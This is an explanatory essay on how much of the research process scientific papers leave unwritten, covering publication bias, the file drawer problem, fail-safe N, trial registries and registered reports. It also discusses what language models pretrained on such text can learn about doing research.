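# How much of the scientific research process is recorded in written text

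## Why it matters what scientific writing leaves out

The research process is everything researchers do to get from a question to a result, including choices, failed attempts, discussions, manual work and interpretation. The written record is all the text a project leaves behind, public or private, including papers, code, laboratory notebooks, messages and referees' reports. Much of the process is never written down, and some of it is altered when it is written down. Historians, sociologists and statisticians have studied this gap for decades, mostly because it affects how far other people can trust and repeat published results. The gap now also matters for language models. They learn first from text, so whatever researchers leave unwritten may limit what a model can learn about doing research.

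### Medawar's charge and the reply to it

The best-known complaint about the gap is *Is the scientific paper a fraud?* (Medawar, 1964), a radio talk by Peter Medawar, a British biologist and Nobel laureate who then directed the National Institute for Medical Research. He thought that papers misrepresent the thinking that led to the work, but not that they misreport facts or that their interpretations are wrong.

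Medawar went through the standard biological paper section by section. He found the methods section acceptable. In the results section, convention obliges the author to list facts without saying what they mean. In the discussion, the author then pretends to ask for the first time whether they mean anything. This order suits an inductive picture of science, in which a scientist observes without expectations and a general statement somehow emerges from the observations. Medawar, following the philosopher Karl Popper, held that nobody works this way. An experimenter starts with an expectation and uses it to decide which observations are relevant, which methods to use and which experiments to run. The expectation comes from guesswork or inspiration, not from a logical procedure. Medawar wanted authors to put the discussion first and admit where their hypotheses came from.

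Medawar's talk contained no measurements. He presented his thesis as a hypothesis and left later speakers in the series to supply the evidence. Fifty years later, in *Revisiting "Is the scientific paper a fraud?"*, Howitt and Wilson (2014) observed that papers now more often open with a hypothesis, but that authors may frame it after seeing the observations it explains. When they do, the paper is a post-hoc reconstruction, which presents the work in a logical order that differs from the order in which it happened.

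Howitt and Wilson also defend the form, pointing out that a paper exists to communicate a finding and that its reader usually has no use for false starts and changes of direction. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2018) quotes this passage in a blog post with the same title as their paper, and he accepts the point. He sees harm when authors give a false or incomplete account of how they designed a study or collected and analysed its data, and when a literature of success stories leads scientists to expect unrealistic results from their own work.

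The defence is sound for readers who want to use a finding, but weaker for those who want to learn how to produce one. Howitt and Wilson were writing about undergraduates in the second group, who form their picture of science from textbooks and articles. They proposed giving students more research exercises with an uncertain outcome and a real chance of failure, according to *How should we teach the fact that science is messy?* (2014), a post on an Imperial College London blog. A language model trained on papers learns from the same kind of text as these students, but that training doesn't include the exercises.

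### Text predictors, and what they minimise

A text predictor is a language model that assigns a probability to every token that could come next in a text. Tokens are short words or fragments of words. After "The cells died within two", a good predictor assigns high probabilities to "hours" and "days" and almost none to "violins". In pretraining, the first stage of building such a model, an algorithm processes a very large body of text and repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probabilities of the tokens that actually came next.

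Cross-entropy loss measures how well a model predicts the next token. If the model gave the actual next token a probability of q, the surprise for that token is −log q. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, so a probability of one half gives a surprise of 0.69 nats and a probability of one in a thousand gives 6.9. The loss is the average surprise over all tokens, so lower is better. It cannot fall to zero because text is not fully predictable, and even a perfect predictor may be unable to determine whether the cells died within two hours or two days.

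In reinforcement learning, which usually comes after pretraining, the model learns instead from its own attempts at tasks, with rewards for good outcomes shaping its later behaviour.

Pretraining text includes scientific papers, and understanding an experiment helps to predict what a paper will report about it. One might infer that a model must be acquiring some of that understanding as its loss on scientific text falls, and that a model that predicted scientific text perfectly would have to be able to do research.

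### The Direct Approach

The clearest statement of the inference comes from the Direct Approach, a forecasting method that Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) published in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models* at Epoch, an institute that studies trends in AI. Their premise is that "indistinguishability implies competence". Suppose an expert judge has to work out whether a text came from a model or from human scientists. If the judge has no way to tell, the model's competence can have no defects, because the judge could have used any defect to identify the model. The converse doesn't hold, since a Go program can play superbly and look nothing like a human player. Barnett and Besiroglu therefore claimed only an upper bound on how hard human-level performance is to reach.

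They scored the test by k-performance, the average amount of output a judge needs to reliably tell the model from a human. In their chess example, a grandmaster needs 250 moves to identify the model. Most games are shorter than that, so the model passes for a grandmaster within a single game and probably plays about as well as one.

A standard identity connects this test to the loss:

H(p, q) = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

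Here p is the true distribution of human text and q is the model's. The left side is the cross-entropy loss. The entropy H(p) is the unpredictability of the text, which no predictor can remove. The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the extra surprise caused by the model's errors. It is also the average evidence per token that an ideal judge gains about whether a human or the model wrote a text.

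In a simplified calculation, a judge who starts at even odds and stops at 90 per cent confidence needs odds of 9 to 1, which takes log 9, or about 2.2 nats, of evidence. If the model's excess loss is 0.02 nats per token, an ideal judge needs about 110 tokens. Human judges are slower. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, a forecast built on the method, used a median guess that they need 53 times as many tokens, or about 5,800. Epoch AI put the average scientific paper at 5,600 tokens and based its threshold on that length. On these guesses, a human judge could read a whole paper by a model with an excess loss of 0.02 without reaching 90 per cent confidence.

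The remaining step uses a scaling law, a fitted curve that relates loss to the number of parameters in a model (N) and the number of tokens it trains on (D):

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E represents the entropy, and the other two terms shrink as the model and its training data grow. The curve shows how much computation is needed to reduce the excess loss to the required level. Barnett's post, *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI*, gave a central estimate of 10^30 to 10^35 arithmetic operations. The largest training runs at the time had used about 10^25.

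The paper calls its estimates highly speculative and notes that the method had not yet been tested empirically. Barnett wrote in his post that he thought the method would most likely turn out to be useless for forecasting. With default settings, the interactive model gave a median date of 2029 for AI with effects comparable to the industrial revolution, but Epoch AI added that this did not represent its authors' overall views. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* compared the model with answers from the XPT, a forecasting tournament whose participants gave less than a 20 per cent chance of such AI by 2070. It concluded that the participants would very likely reject the model's assumptions.

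In *Review of Epoch’s Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere (2023) was more favorable. He called the approach elegant and recommended publication, but stressed that it produces a conditional forecast of an upper bound. One condition is that language is ergodic, which means roughly that a long enough sample of text shows all of the language's statistical regularities. Sempere wondered whether this holds for texts with new scientific discoveries, since a model's training data contain no texts from the future.

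The Direct Approach is now outdated as a forecast. It describes a model that learns by imitating text, and developers have since put a great deal of effort into reinforcement learning on top of pretraining. The inference behind it still matters, because pretraining is still the stage in which a model takes in the scientific literature.

### The product and the process

Barnett's post used scientific research as its worked example and reduced it to writing high-quality papers. He acknowledged that real research also involves proposing hypotheses, devising experiments and collecting data, but argued that if the papers are good, and neither fraudulent nor based on selective analysis, then presumably some process that reliably performs the essential steps produced them. This is a fair presumption about human authors, since it is hard to write a sound report of an experiment without running it.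 Applied to a text predictor, however, it assumes the point in dispute, because a model might learn to produce such papers through a different process.

Suppose a paper reports that 62 per cent of the treated cells survived. That number came from the experiment and can't be worked out from the earlier text. A perfect text predictor would spread its probability over the plausible values, and in the identity above, its loss on 62 would count entirely as entropy, not error. When the same model writes a paper, it picks a plausible number, which a judge can fault by repeating the experiment but not from the text alone. Barnett and Besiroglu do allow their judge tools and unlimited time, but they predict the judge's verdict from a loss measured only on text.

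The training loss is calculated only on text that was written down. If researchers tried twelve things and wrote about only the last, the loss does not directly penalise a model for not knowing about the other eleven, although the model might infer something about them from the finished text. A reader raised another problem in a comment under Barnett's post. Developers have probably already used most of the scientific papers they can get, so adding other kinds of text could keep lowering the overall loss without improving scientific ability.

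How much a model can learn about research from pretraining therefore depends partly on which parts of the research process exist as text and where that text is.

### Five kinds of gap

An invented project can show what papers leave out. Marta, a biologist, wants to know whether a certain sugar helps yeast survive freezing. She runs eleven trials in four months and sees no effect. One weekend the incubator overheats. She is about to throw the warm flasks away when a colleague remarks in the corridor that a former student of his once had good luck with overheated cultures. She freezes them, and most of the cells survive. She repeats the experiment, this time heating the flasks on purpose, and publishes a paper. In the introduction she proposes that mild heat protects yeast against freezing, and the experiments she reports confirm it.

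Marta's sugar trials and the broken incubator are recorded only in her notebook. A summer student completes a study of the heat treatment on a second strain, finds no effect and leaves, and nobody writes a report. The instruction in the paper's methods section is to thaw the tubes gently. Marta's successor follows it and loses half of his cells, until she shows him in person a wrist movement that she has never managed to describe.

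The project has left five kinds of gap:

- Work written up in a false order. The paper starts from the heat hypothesis, which in fact came out of an accident.
- Work written but kept private. The notebook holds the eleven sugar trials and the incubator failure, and no outsider can read it.
- Work never written up. The summer student's study exists as a folder of numbers. Researchers speak of the file drawer when they mean completed studies that nobody publishes, most often because the results were null, that is, gave no statistically significant support to the effect in question.
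- Knowledge only spoken. The colleague's remark changed the course of the project and left no trace in writing.
- Skill never put into words. The thawing technique is a piece of tacit knowledge, which people use without having stated it, whether or not they could.

The boundaries between these categories are not sharp. If Marta had written the corridor remark in her notebook, it would have become private text. The distinctions are still useful because each kind of gap has to be filled differently. A developer could train a model on Marta's notebook as soon as she handed it over, and a company can already train on its own internal logs. Somebody would first have to write up the student's study. Capturing corridor talk requires a recording, and teaching the wrist movement may require a video or practice with a real tube.

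Papers that present research in a false order are already public, and training a model on more of them doesn't help. As the model gets better at predicting these papers, it gets better at putting the hypothesis first. Reinforcement learning might avoid some of this problem, because a model that makes its own attempts can also learn from its failures in the order they occur. But this only works where the outcome can be scored, which is easier for a computer program than for a yeast experiment.

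## What a predictor of finished papers can infer about the work behind them

Suppose a broken incubator heats Marta's yeast before she freezes it, and her paper reports the heating but not the malfunction. A reader who knows the field might still suspect an accident if nothing in the earlier literature gave a reason to heat yeast before freezing it. Finished papers often contain such traces of the work behind them, and a text predictor that picks them up can make more accurate predictions.

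### The process as a hidden variable

Let x be a text and z the process that produced it, including the steps nobody wrote down. The probability of the text is

p(x) = Σ p(z) p(x|z)

The sum runs over all possible processes z, where p(z) is how common a process is and p(x|z) is the probability that it ends in exactly this text, x. *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts* (Ruan, Band and colleagues, 2025) models the thoughts behind a piece of writing in the same way, and gives research papers as an example of text that compresses a long thought process.

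Pretraining shows the model only the finished text, but rewards it for inferring the work behind that text wherever the work changes what is written. Imagine a field in which half of the laboratories fix their sample size in advance, while the other half keep adding subjects until the p-value falls below 0.05, the usual threshold for significance. Just under that threshold lie 10 per cent of the p-values in papers from the first group and 40 per cent of those from the second. No paper mentions the practice. A crude predictor gives every p-value a 25 per cent chance of falling just under 0.05. A better one also starts at 25 per cent, but after one p-value lands there, the odds are four to one that the laboratory kept adding subjects, and the chance for the next p-value from the same laboratory rises to 34 per cent. If that one lands there too, the surprise is 1.08 nats instead of 1.39. To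 make this gain, the model needs some internal stand-in for the unreported practice.

The formula also shows that text alone cannot distinguish two processes that give every possible text the same probability. Moving probability from one to the other leaves p(x) unchanged, so the loss, however low, is the same whichever process the model treats as real. Statisticians call such processes non-identifiable. Similarly, *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) reports that, for single tokens, features of the earlier text that do not change the next-token probabilities do not affect the loss. The mathematical model in *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) allows several combinations of hidden concepts to produce the same sentence, and some concepts to leave no trace in it.

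Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, put an upper limit on how often any system can recover a speaker's intended meaning from the words alone. The limit applies even to a perfect learner with infinite text. It depends on how much uncertainty the words leave about the meaning:

H(M|U) = H(M|U,C) + I(M;C|U)

M is the meaning, U the utterance and C the context. The first term on the right is the uncertainty left for a listener who knows the context, and the second is the uncertainty the context would remove. Cheng and Cotterell tested their limits on artificial languages, omitted pronouns in Mandarin and descriptions of colours, not on research, but the identity holds for any three variables. If M is the research process, U the paper and C the laboratory notebook, the second term measures what the notebook would add. In Marta's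 case that would include the eleven sugar trials, which further training on her paper would not supply.

A model can still fill such a gap with a guess. Ruan and colleagues had one language model write out the thoughts that might lie behind a text, then trained a small model on the text and these added thoughts, which made the small model better at mathematics. The invented thoughts supply missing background and reasoning in a clean, consistent form, which is useful for a derivation. For Marta's paper, though, the same method would probably produce a good biological reason for trying heat and fail to mention the incubator.

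### Yudkowsky's argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, argued in the post *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that a model trained on human text need not be limited to the abilities of the people who wrote it (Yudkowsky, 2023). One of his examples is a list in which each line gives the product of two prime numbers, followed by the primes themselves. The list's writer only had to choose primes and multiply them. But a model that reads the product first has to factor it to predict the primes, and no known method on ordinary computers can do this fast enough when the primes are large.

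Yudkowsky thinks much ordinary text is somewhat harder to predict than to write. Researchers write a results section after seeing what happened, but a predictor has to infer the results before reading them. An author may work for days on a passage that a model must predict with a fixed number of computing steps per token. Even mistakes are easier to make than to predict, since predicting one requires enough knowledge of the writer to tell which mistake is coming.

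A 2026 blog post, *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, retells another example, which it credits to Yudkowsky and Soares. Doctors taking notes on a new disease they don't understand record that a bat farmer came in with a cough and later developed a fever. They need no theory of the disease to write this, but a model that had one would predict the fever better. *AI and humanity's long conversation* (2026) gives a milder example from a geometry proof, where the next token names a point. Someone who knows geometry and has read the previous page can be almost certain which point it is, while other readers can only guess.

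Readers of Yudkowsky's post objected that he had drawn a conclusion about what the trained models are from a description of their training task. Some also disputed his statement that the task is harder than being a human. One critic accepted a weaker version, that human ability is not enough to solve the task completely. This is enough to answer the claim that a model's ability is limited to that of the humans who wrote its training text. It doesn't settle how close any real model comes to solving the task, or whether the model learns how to do research in the process.

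### Noise in the results

The results section is Yudkowsky's most relevant example here, but it is weaker than it looks because part of every experimental result is noise. Like the 62 per cent survival figure, that noise counts as entropy, which no predictor can eliminate.

How large this part is depends on the predictor. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) defines the random content of data relative to the observer's computing time. One example is a secure pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short random seed into a long string of digits. For an observer with unlimited computing time, the string is no more random than the seed. Finzi and colleagues prove that for an observer with realistic limits, the string is almost entirely random and contains almost no structure to learn. The primes in Yudkowsky's list are similar. Their product determines them,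 but no practical predictor will find them if they are large, as Yudkowsky says of GPT.

A token can therefore be very hard to predict without helping a model learn anything. Experimental results fall between the pseudorandom digits and the geometry proof. Whether heated yeast survives freezing depends on biology that a model could partly work out from other papers, but the exact survival rate also depends on who thawed the tubes. Yudkowsky's argument applies to the biology. The loss alone doesn't show how much of the prediction error comes from the biology and how much from the thawing, because it averages the two together.

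### Abstracts that give away the result

The abstract usually comes before the results section, so a model predicting the results only has to stay consistent with a finding the abstract has already stated.

A defender of Yudkowsky could answer that order makes no difference to the total surprise. If a is the abstract and m the rest of the paper,

−log p(a, m) = −log p(a) − log p(m|a) = −log p(m) − log p(a|m)

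The model still has to predict the finding, but it does so earlier, when it has seen little more than a title. It learns which findings go with which titles, and then which methods go with which findings. Marta needed a prediction in the other direction, from a method to its outcome.

An ideal predictor could use Bayes's rule to convert predictions of experiments from findings into predictions of findings from experiments. A learner with limited computing power may not be able to. Finzi and colleagues note that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and that language models learn English better from left to right than backwards. In their own experiments, some orderings of the same data led to better performance on unfamiliar tasks despite a worse training loss. Moving abstracts to the end of papers might therefore teach a model more about experiments while worsening its training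 loss. The doctors' case notes need no such rearrangement because they already record symptoms in the order they appeared.

### Successes without their failures

Unreported failures are a more serious obstacle. Suppose researchers try method A 400 times with a 20 per cent success rate, and method B 100 times with an 80 per cent success rate. Each method produces 80 successes.

| | Method A | Method B |
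|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 400 | 100 |
| Successes, all published | 80 | 80 |
| Failures | 320 | 20 |
| Failures published, if one in ten is | 32 | 2 |
| Success rate among published attempts | 71% | 98% |
| True success rate | 20% | 80% |

If researchers publish only successes, the literature has 80 papers on each method. The same papers would exist if each method had been tried 160 times and had worked half the time. A model could predict all of them perfectly and still provide no basis for recommending B over the other method.

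When researchers also publish one failure in ten, there are 32 reported failures for A and 2 for B, which restores the ranking. The apparent success rates are still badly wrong, since A seems to work in 71 per cent of cases. Recovering the true rates requires multiplying the reported failures by ten, which is possible only if the reporting rate is known to be one in ten for both methods. Studies that follow planned research to publication have measured such reporting rates in some fields.

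If failures with both methods are reported at the same unknown rate, the ranking is still correct, but the success rates are uncertain. At a reporting rate of one half, for example, A would work in 56 per cent of attempts and B in 95 per cent. If the reporting rates differ, the ranking can also be wrong. People who fail with a method that is supposed to be easy may blame themselves and not report the failure. Suppose they report 1 per cent of their failures with B but 80 per cent of those with A. The 2 reported failures with B then represent 200 real ones, and the 32 with A represent 40, so A is the better method, working in 67 per cent of attempts compared with 29 per cent for B.

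The example leaves out everything else that papers contain. Authors sometimes admit that a method works inconsistently, and review articles compare methods. Such remarks make the text differ between the two cases, so a model can lower its loss by learning from them. How often authors make them is an empirical question.

### Options nobody chose

Even if every researcher published every failure, the record would contain outcomes only for things that somebody tried. Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues called this the selective labels problem in 2017 and used bail decisions as an example. A judge decides whether to release a defendant before trial, and anyone can see whether the defendant comes back to court only if the judge releases them. A model trained on these outcomes is trained on people judges considered safe, partly for reasons missing from the files, such as how the person behaved in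 the courtroom. Its predictions may be badly wrong for the people judges kept in jail.

Scientists select in a similar way. A chemist might attempt a difficult synthesis only when the starting material looks unusually pure, and never write down that reason. The notebooks would show a high success rate, and a model trained on them would recommend the synthesis for ordinary material too.

Lakkaraju and colleagues partly solved this problem by using the differences between judges. If defendants are assigned to judges more or less at random, the records of lenient judges show what happens to people whom strict judges would have jailed. This comparison is harder to make in science because scientists mostly choose their own problems. It also gives no information about options that everyone rejects, so someone has to try those to find out how they turn out. Yang, Yin and Wu (2026), in *Discovery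 Foundation Models*, make the general point that more data of the same kind cannot separate two mechanisms that predict the same observations, whereas an intervention can.

### The 2026 position papers

Several position papers from 2026 apply such arguments to AI systems that propose hypotheses, run experiments and write up the results. Their central claims about missing text are mostly untested.

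Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, argue that published papers omit both tacit knowledge and failures, and that training on more papers can't restore either. They conclude that a model cannot learn when to abandon a hypothesis from a corpus filtered for success. Their experiment shows that models from different companies propose similar hypotheses, which doesn't test that conclusion. The conclusion is also stronger than their argument supports, because some published text does describe abandoned hypotheses. Bisht and colleagues themselves recount how crystallographers resisted the discovery of quasicrystals for years before accepting it. They limit their case to the natural sciences and acknowledge that AI systems can work more autonomously in mathematics, where software can check a proof in seconds.

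*Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026) tries to quantify the problem using the "null result gap", which is the share of published hypotheses that the literature presents as successful minus the share that are true or replicate. For psychology, it puts these shares at 92 and 36 per cent, a gap of 0.56, and it describes all such figures as rough estimates. Despite its name, the gap does not count missing null results. In the example of methods A and B, the gap would be zero if all 160 published successes were genuine, even though 340 failures are missing from the literature.

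Chauhan also argues that AI systems make the distortion worse when they retrieve papers, summarise them and judge the results. Chauhan assigns these stages multipliers of 1.4, 1.3 and 1.2, for a combined factor of about 2.18. The multipliers are based loosely on related studies and were not measured in a working system. Lower multipliers still give amplification, but this is a weak check because by definition no multiplier can be below 1.

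Lee (2026), in *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*, claims that models trained on the literature overestimate how often experiments succeed. Lee acknowledges that the paper contains no empirical validation, but proposes a test. Researchers would show a model only what was known at the start of 200 to 500 completed clinical trials and compare its estimated chances of success with what happened. They would then repeat the test after giving the model records of related successes, failures or both. Lee expects that successes alone would make the estimates worse.

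The outcome is less certain than Lee suggests, because the literature also contains statistics about failure. Lee cites a review reporting that more than 90 per cent of drug candidates entering clinical trials are never approved. A model can learn that figure from the review and give a new drug low odds of approval without reading many reports of failed trials. It would need more than the average to tell which drugs are likely to fail and why.

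## Tracking planned studies to publication

To find out how many failures are missing from a literature, an investigator needs a list of studies made before the results were known. Funders, ethics committees and drug regulators keep such lists because researchers have to apply to them before starting work. The investigator looks for a publication from every study on the list and writes to the researchers when none turns up. The share of studies without a publication is the size of the file drawer for that list. If the investigator can also learn how each study came out, comparing the publication rates of successes and failures shows how strongly the result affects publication.

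This takes years of waiting and a lot of correspondence. Many researchers have relied instead on a formula that needs only the published studies.

### Fail-safe N

In *The “file drawer problem” and tolerance for null results* (1979), Robert Rosenthal, the psychologist who named the problem, described an extreme possibility in which no effect in a field is real, journals contain the 5 per cent of studies that reached significance by chance, and the other 95 per cent remain unpublished in file drawers. He thought nobody could count the unreported studies, so he asked how many it would take to overturn the conclusion of a meta-analysis, a statistical combination of many studies of one question.

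His answer starts from the Z-score of each study, the number of standard errors by which the observed effect exceeds zero. If there is no real effect, a Z-score averages 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the sum of k independent Z-scores has a standard deviation of √k. Dividing the sum by √k therefore gives a combined Z-score, which is significant at the 5 per cent level (one-sided) if it exceeds 1.645. Now add N unpublished studies whose Z-scores average zero. The sum stays the same while the number of studies grows, and the result stops being significant when

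ΣZ / √(k + N) = 1.645

Squaring both sides and solving for N gives the fail-safe N:

N = (ΣZ)² / 2.706 − k

Ten published studies with a Z-score of 2 each have a sum of 20, so N is 400/2.706 − 10, or about 138. Rosenthal suggested that publication bias is unlikely to matter when N exceeds 5k + 10, as Fragkos, Tsagris and Frangos (2014) recount in *Publication Bias in Meta-Analysis*. For ten studies, the threshold is 60, well below 138.

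The method's weak point is its assumption that the missing studies have an average effect of zero. In 1978 Rosenthal and Donald Rubin calculated that it would take about 65,000 hidden studies to cancel 345 published ones on how people's expectations influence others. Elashoff replied in the same journal issue that 345 might be enough if the hidden studies could have negative results. Heene (2010), in *A brief history of the Fail Safe Number in Applied Research*, points out that this objection appeared a year before Rosenthal's best-known paper on the method.

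Jeffrey Scargle, a NASA scientist, explained that if the effect is not real and researchers publish only the studies with high Z-scores, the Z-scores of the unpublished studies must average below zero. With a cut-off at 1.645, the average is −0.11, which is small but adds up over many studies. In 1988, Iyengar and Greenhouse proposed a corrected formula that takes this into account. For the ten studies above, it lowers the fail-safe number from 138 to 59, just under Rosenthal's threshold.

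Scargle (1999), in *The "File-Drawer" Problem in Scientific Inference*, also worked through a case in which researchers run 1,000 studies of an effect that does not exist and publish only the 50 that reach significance. The published studies have an average Z-score of 2.06, and their combined p-value of about 10⁻⁴⁸ seems to rule out chance. Rosenthal's formula gives a fail-safe N of nearly 3,900. A reviewer would doubt that so many unpublished studies exist and would accept the effect, although the 950 unpublished studies are enough to account for the published results.

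The formula remained popular. Heene found 520 meta-analyses from 1979 to 2008 that used it, and the number rose steeply over that period. Fragkos and colleagues cite reviews in which 22 per cent of meta-analyses in psychology and 30 per cent in ecology used it. Even a corrected version only describes how fragile a conclusion is. It cannot estimate how many unpublished studies exist, because that requires a list of planned studies.

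### Survey experiments from proposal to print

The clearest count in the social sciences comes from Time-sharing Experiments for the Social Sciences (TESS), a programme that runs survey experiments on representative samples of American adults. Researchers compete for places, referees assess their proposals, and each study must have a sample large enough to detect the effect being tested. A null result from TESS is therefore hard to blame on poor study design.

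Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits (2014), in *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences*, tracked all 249 TESS experiments conducted from 2002 to 2012. They searched for papers and emailed the researchers behind more than 100 studies for which the search found nothing. They excluded seven book chapters and 21 studies whose publication status or findings they could not establish, which left 221. They classed a result as strong if the data supported all or most of the hypotheses, null if the data supported few or none, and mixed otherwise.

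| Result | Studies | Never written up | Written up, not published | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Null | 48 | 31 (65%) | 7 (15%) | 10 (21%) |
| Mixed | 82 | 10 (12%) | 32 (39%) | 40 (49%) |
| Strong | 91 | 4 (4%) | 31 (34%) | 56 (62%) |
| All | 221 | 45 (20%) | 70 (32%) | 106 (48%) |

Strong results were three times as likely as null results to reach a journal. Almost all of this difference arose before any editor saw a manuscript. Journals published 59 per cent of the written-up studies with null results and 64 per cent of those with strong results, a difference that could easily be due to chance. However, that comparison includes only 17 null papers, and researchers may have written those up because they were unusually interesting.

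Editors could still have had an influence, because authors anticipate their decisions. Franco and colleagues received 26 detailed replies from researchers who had not written up a null result. Fifteen had given up because they believed the paper had no chance of publication, even when they found the result interesting. Nine had put other work first. The other two had published papers that supported their original hypotheses, using smaller and less representative samples.

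A much larger survey, reported by the publisher Springer Nature in 2025, had similar results. Nearly all of the roughly 11,000 researchers surveyed saw value in null results, but only about 30 per cent of those who had obtained some had submitted them to a journal. People who answer a survey on this subject probably care about it more than most, so the true share may be lower.

The TESS figures do not fit Rosenthal's extreme picture. Strong results were the most common overall, and of the 115 unpublished studies, only 38 had null results, while 42 had mixed results and 35 had strong ones. Researchers also abandon studies with strong results, for reasons unrelated to significance.

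A reader would need measured rates like these to correct the literature on methods A and B, which actually work in 20 and 80 per cent of attempts respectively. If researchers published successes and failures at the TESS rates for strong and null results, A would seem to work in 42 per cent of attempts and B in 92 per cent. TESS covers one type of study with unusually good funding, so it provides little evidence on whether the rates are the same for different methods. Franco and colleagues expect the bias to be at least as severe elsewhere, because researchers have more reason to publish data that were hard to get.

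### Drug trials

Drug trials are the best-documented case because companies that want to sell a drug in the United States must report all of its mid- and late-stage trials to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). FDA reviewers then judge each trial themselves. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2008), a study led by the psychiatrist Erick Turner, examined whether 74 such trials of 12 antidepressants had been published in journals. Companies and researchers had published 37 of the 38 trials that the FDA judged positive but only 14 of the 36 it judged negative or questionable, according to a summary in NEJM Clinician.

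The gaps also varied widely between drugs. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* breaks the same data down by drug and gives an unpublished share of zero for fluoxetine and 67 per cent for bupropion. With gaps this uneven, a ranking of the drugs based only on published trials may be wrong.

Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the analysis with 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. They counted a trial as transparently reported if it had a journal article that agreed with the FDA's verdict. The share of negative trials reported transparently rose from 11 per cent for the older drugs to 47 per cent (seven of 15) for the newer ones. The journals overstated the benefit of the newer drugs by 0.05 standard deviations, half as much as for the older ones. Improvement was uneven, and with only 15 negative trials, a single company's conduct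 has a large effect on the average. None of vilazodone's five negative trials appeared in journals, though both of its positive trials did.

A model that learned about vilazodone only from journal articles on its trials would have seen two successes and no failures. The failures are recorded in the FDA's reviews of all seven trials, which are on a public website. A developer who wanted a model to learn about them would only need to include those reviews in its training text.

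Trial registries, public databases where researchers announce a trial and can later post its results, have extended this kind of record. In *Nonregistration, Discontinuation, and Nonpublication of Randomized Trials*, Speich, Taji Heravi and colleagues (2025) tracked 347 randomised trials that ethics committees in Switzerland, Germany, Britain and Canada approved in 2016. Eight and a half years later, 72 per cent had results in a journal article. Including results posted in registries raised the share to 80 per cent, which left one trial in five with no public results.

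By an equivalent measure, 59 per cent of trials approved in the early 2000s had public results, compared with 82 per cent of those approved in 2012, so most of the improvement came in the first decade. Academic trials account for most of the remaining gap. Companies had made results public for 92 per cent of their trials, against 66 per cent for universities, hospitals and other sponsors. Companies posted results in a registry for 85 per cent of their trials, and the other sponsors did so for 10 per cent.

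Audits that start from registries find that similar shares of trials are published in journals: 69 per cent of 1,091 trials in *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities*, 70 per cent of 908 trials in *Exploring the publication gap in pediatric randomized clinical trials* and 65 per cent of 200 trials in *Towards monitoring of global health research*. These audits miss unregistered trials, which made up about 6 per cent of those Speich and colleagues followed. The paediatric figure covers only completed trials, and researchers are much less likely to publish trials that stopped early.

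These audits count missing trials without sorting them by outcome, so they give no direct evidence on whether the missing trials are mostly failures.

Laboratory experiments on animals have no comparable regulator, but ethics committees approve them too. In 2020 Mira van der Naald and colleagues reported on a sample of animal protocols they had followed for seven years at a Dutch university hospital. About 60 per cent had led to at least one article or abstract. Those publications accounted for only 26 per cent of the 5,590 animals used, so much of the unreported work belonged to projects that count as published.

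### Papers accepted before the results exist

Most sciences have no list of planned studies, but researchers can still measure how often published papers report success. Lee cites an analysis by Daniele Fanelli of more than 4,600 papers from many disciplines, in which the share with positive results passed 80 per cent after 1999 and peaked at 88.6 per cent in 2005. McGreivy and Hakim reviewed 82 papers that used machine learning to solve equations of fluid flow. They found that 93 per cent claimed to beat standard methods, and that 79 per cent of those claims relied on comparison with a weak standard method. These percentages suggest that some failures go unpublished, but a high success rate could also mean that researchers choose their hypotheses well.

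Registered reports are one way to separate the two explanations. Authors submit their question and methods before collecting data, and the journal commits to publishing the paper whatever the result. In 2021, Anne Scheel and colleagues compared registered reports with ordinary papers in psychology. According to Lee, 96 per cent of the 152 ordinary papers reported a positive result, but only 44 per cent of the 71 registered reports did.

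If 44 per cent of all psychology studies had positive results, selective publication alone could produce the 96 per cent found in journals only if positive results were about 30 times as likely to be published as negative ones. In the TESS data, strong results were three times as likely to be published as null ones. Part of the gap between 44 and 96 per cent may come from differences in the hypotheses tested, since many registered reports repeat earlier studies that somebody already doubted, and researchers may choose the format when they are unsure of the outcome. Another part probably comes from changes researchers make between planning a study and describing it in an ordinary paper.

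The difference also affects how much a text predictor can gain by working out which hypotheses are true. If 96 per cent of hypotheses in ordinary papers succeed, a model that always assigns success that probability has an average loss of 0.17 nats on the outcome. For registered reports, at 44 per cent, the best constant guess has a loss of 0.69 nats, so there is four times as much loss to remove. So far there are too few registered reports for this to make much difference to a model's training.

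### What published studies leave out

One of these changes is hypothesising after the results are known, which the psychologist Norbert Kerr named HARKing in 1998. It means presenting a hypothesis that came from the data as if it had come first, and is a form of the false order that Medawar complained about. Marta's paper is a mild case, because she ran a new experiment to test her idea about heat. If she had reported the accidental batch as the test, the hypothesis could not have failed.

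Authors also drop the experimental conditions, measurements or hypotheses that did not work out. A reader of the paper cannot see the omission, but an investigator can find it if an earlier document describes the whole study.

TESS keeps its questionnaires, so they can be compared with the resulting articles. In a talk in December 2014, Franco and colleagues did this for political science experiments. The average questionnaire had 3.1 experimental conditions and 8.7 outcome measures, while the average article mentioned 2.6 conditions and 5.5 outcomes. The average for other survey items was 6.1 in the questionnaires and 2.4 in the articles. The omissions matter because every additional outcome is another chance of a false positive. With nine independent outcomes and no real effects, the chance that at least one is significant at the 5 per cent level is 37 per cent. A reader who knows of only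 five outcomes would calculate 23 per cent.

In 2016 the same researchers published a study of the psychology experiments in TESS. About 40 per cent of the papers left out some experimental conditions, and about 70 per cent left out some outcomes. Reported effects were roughly twice as large as unreported ones and about three times as likely to be statistically significant.

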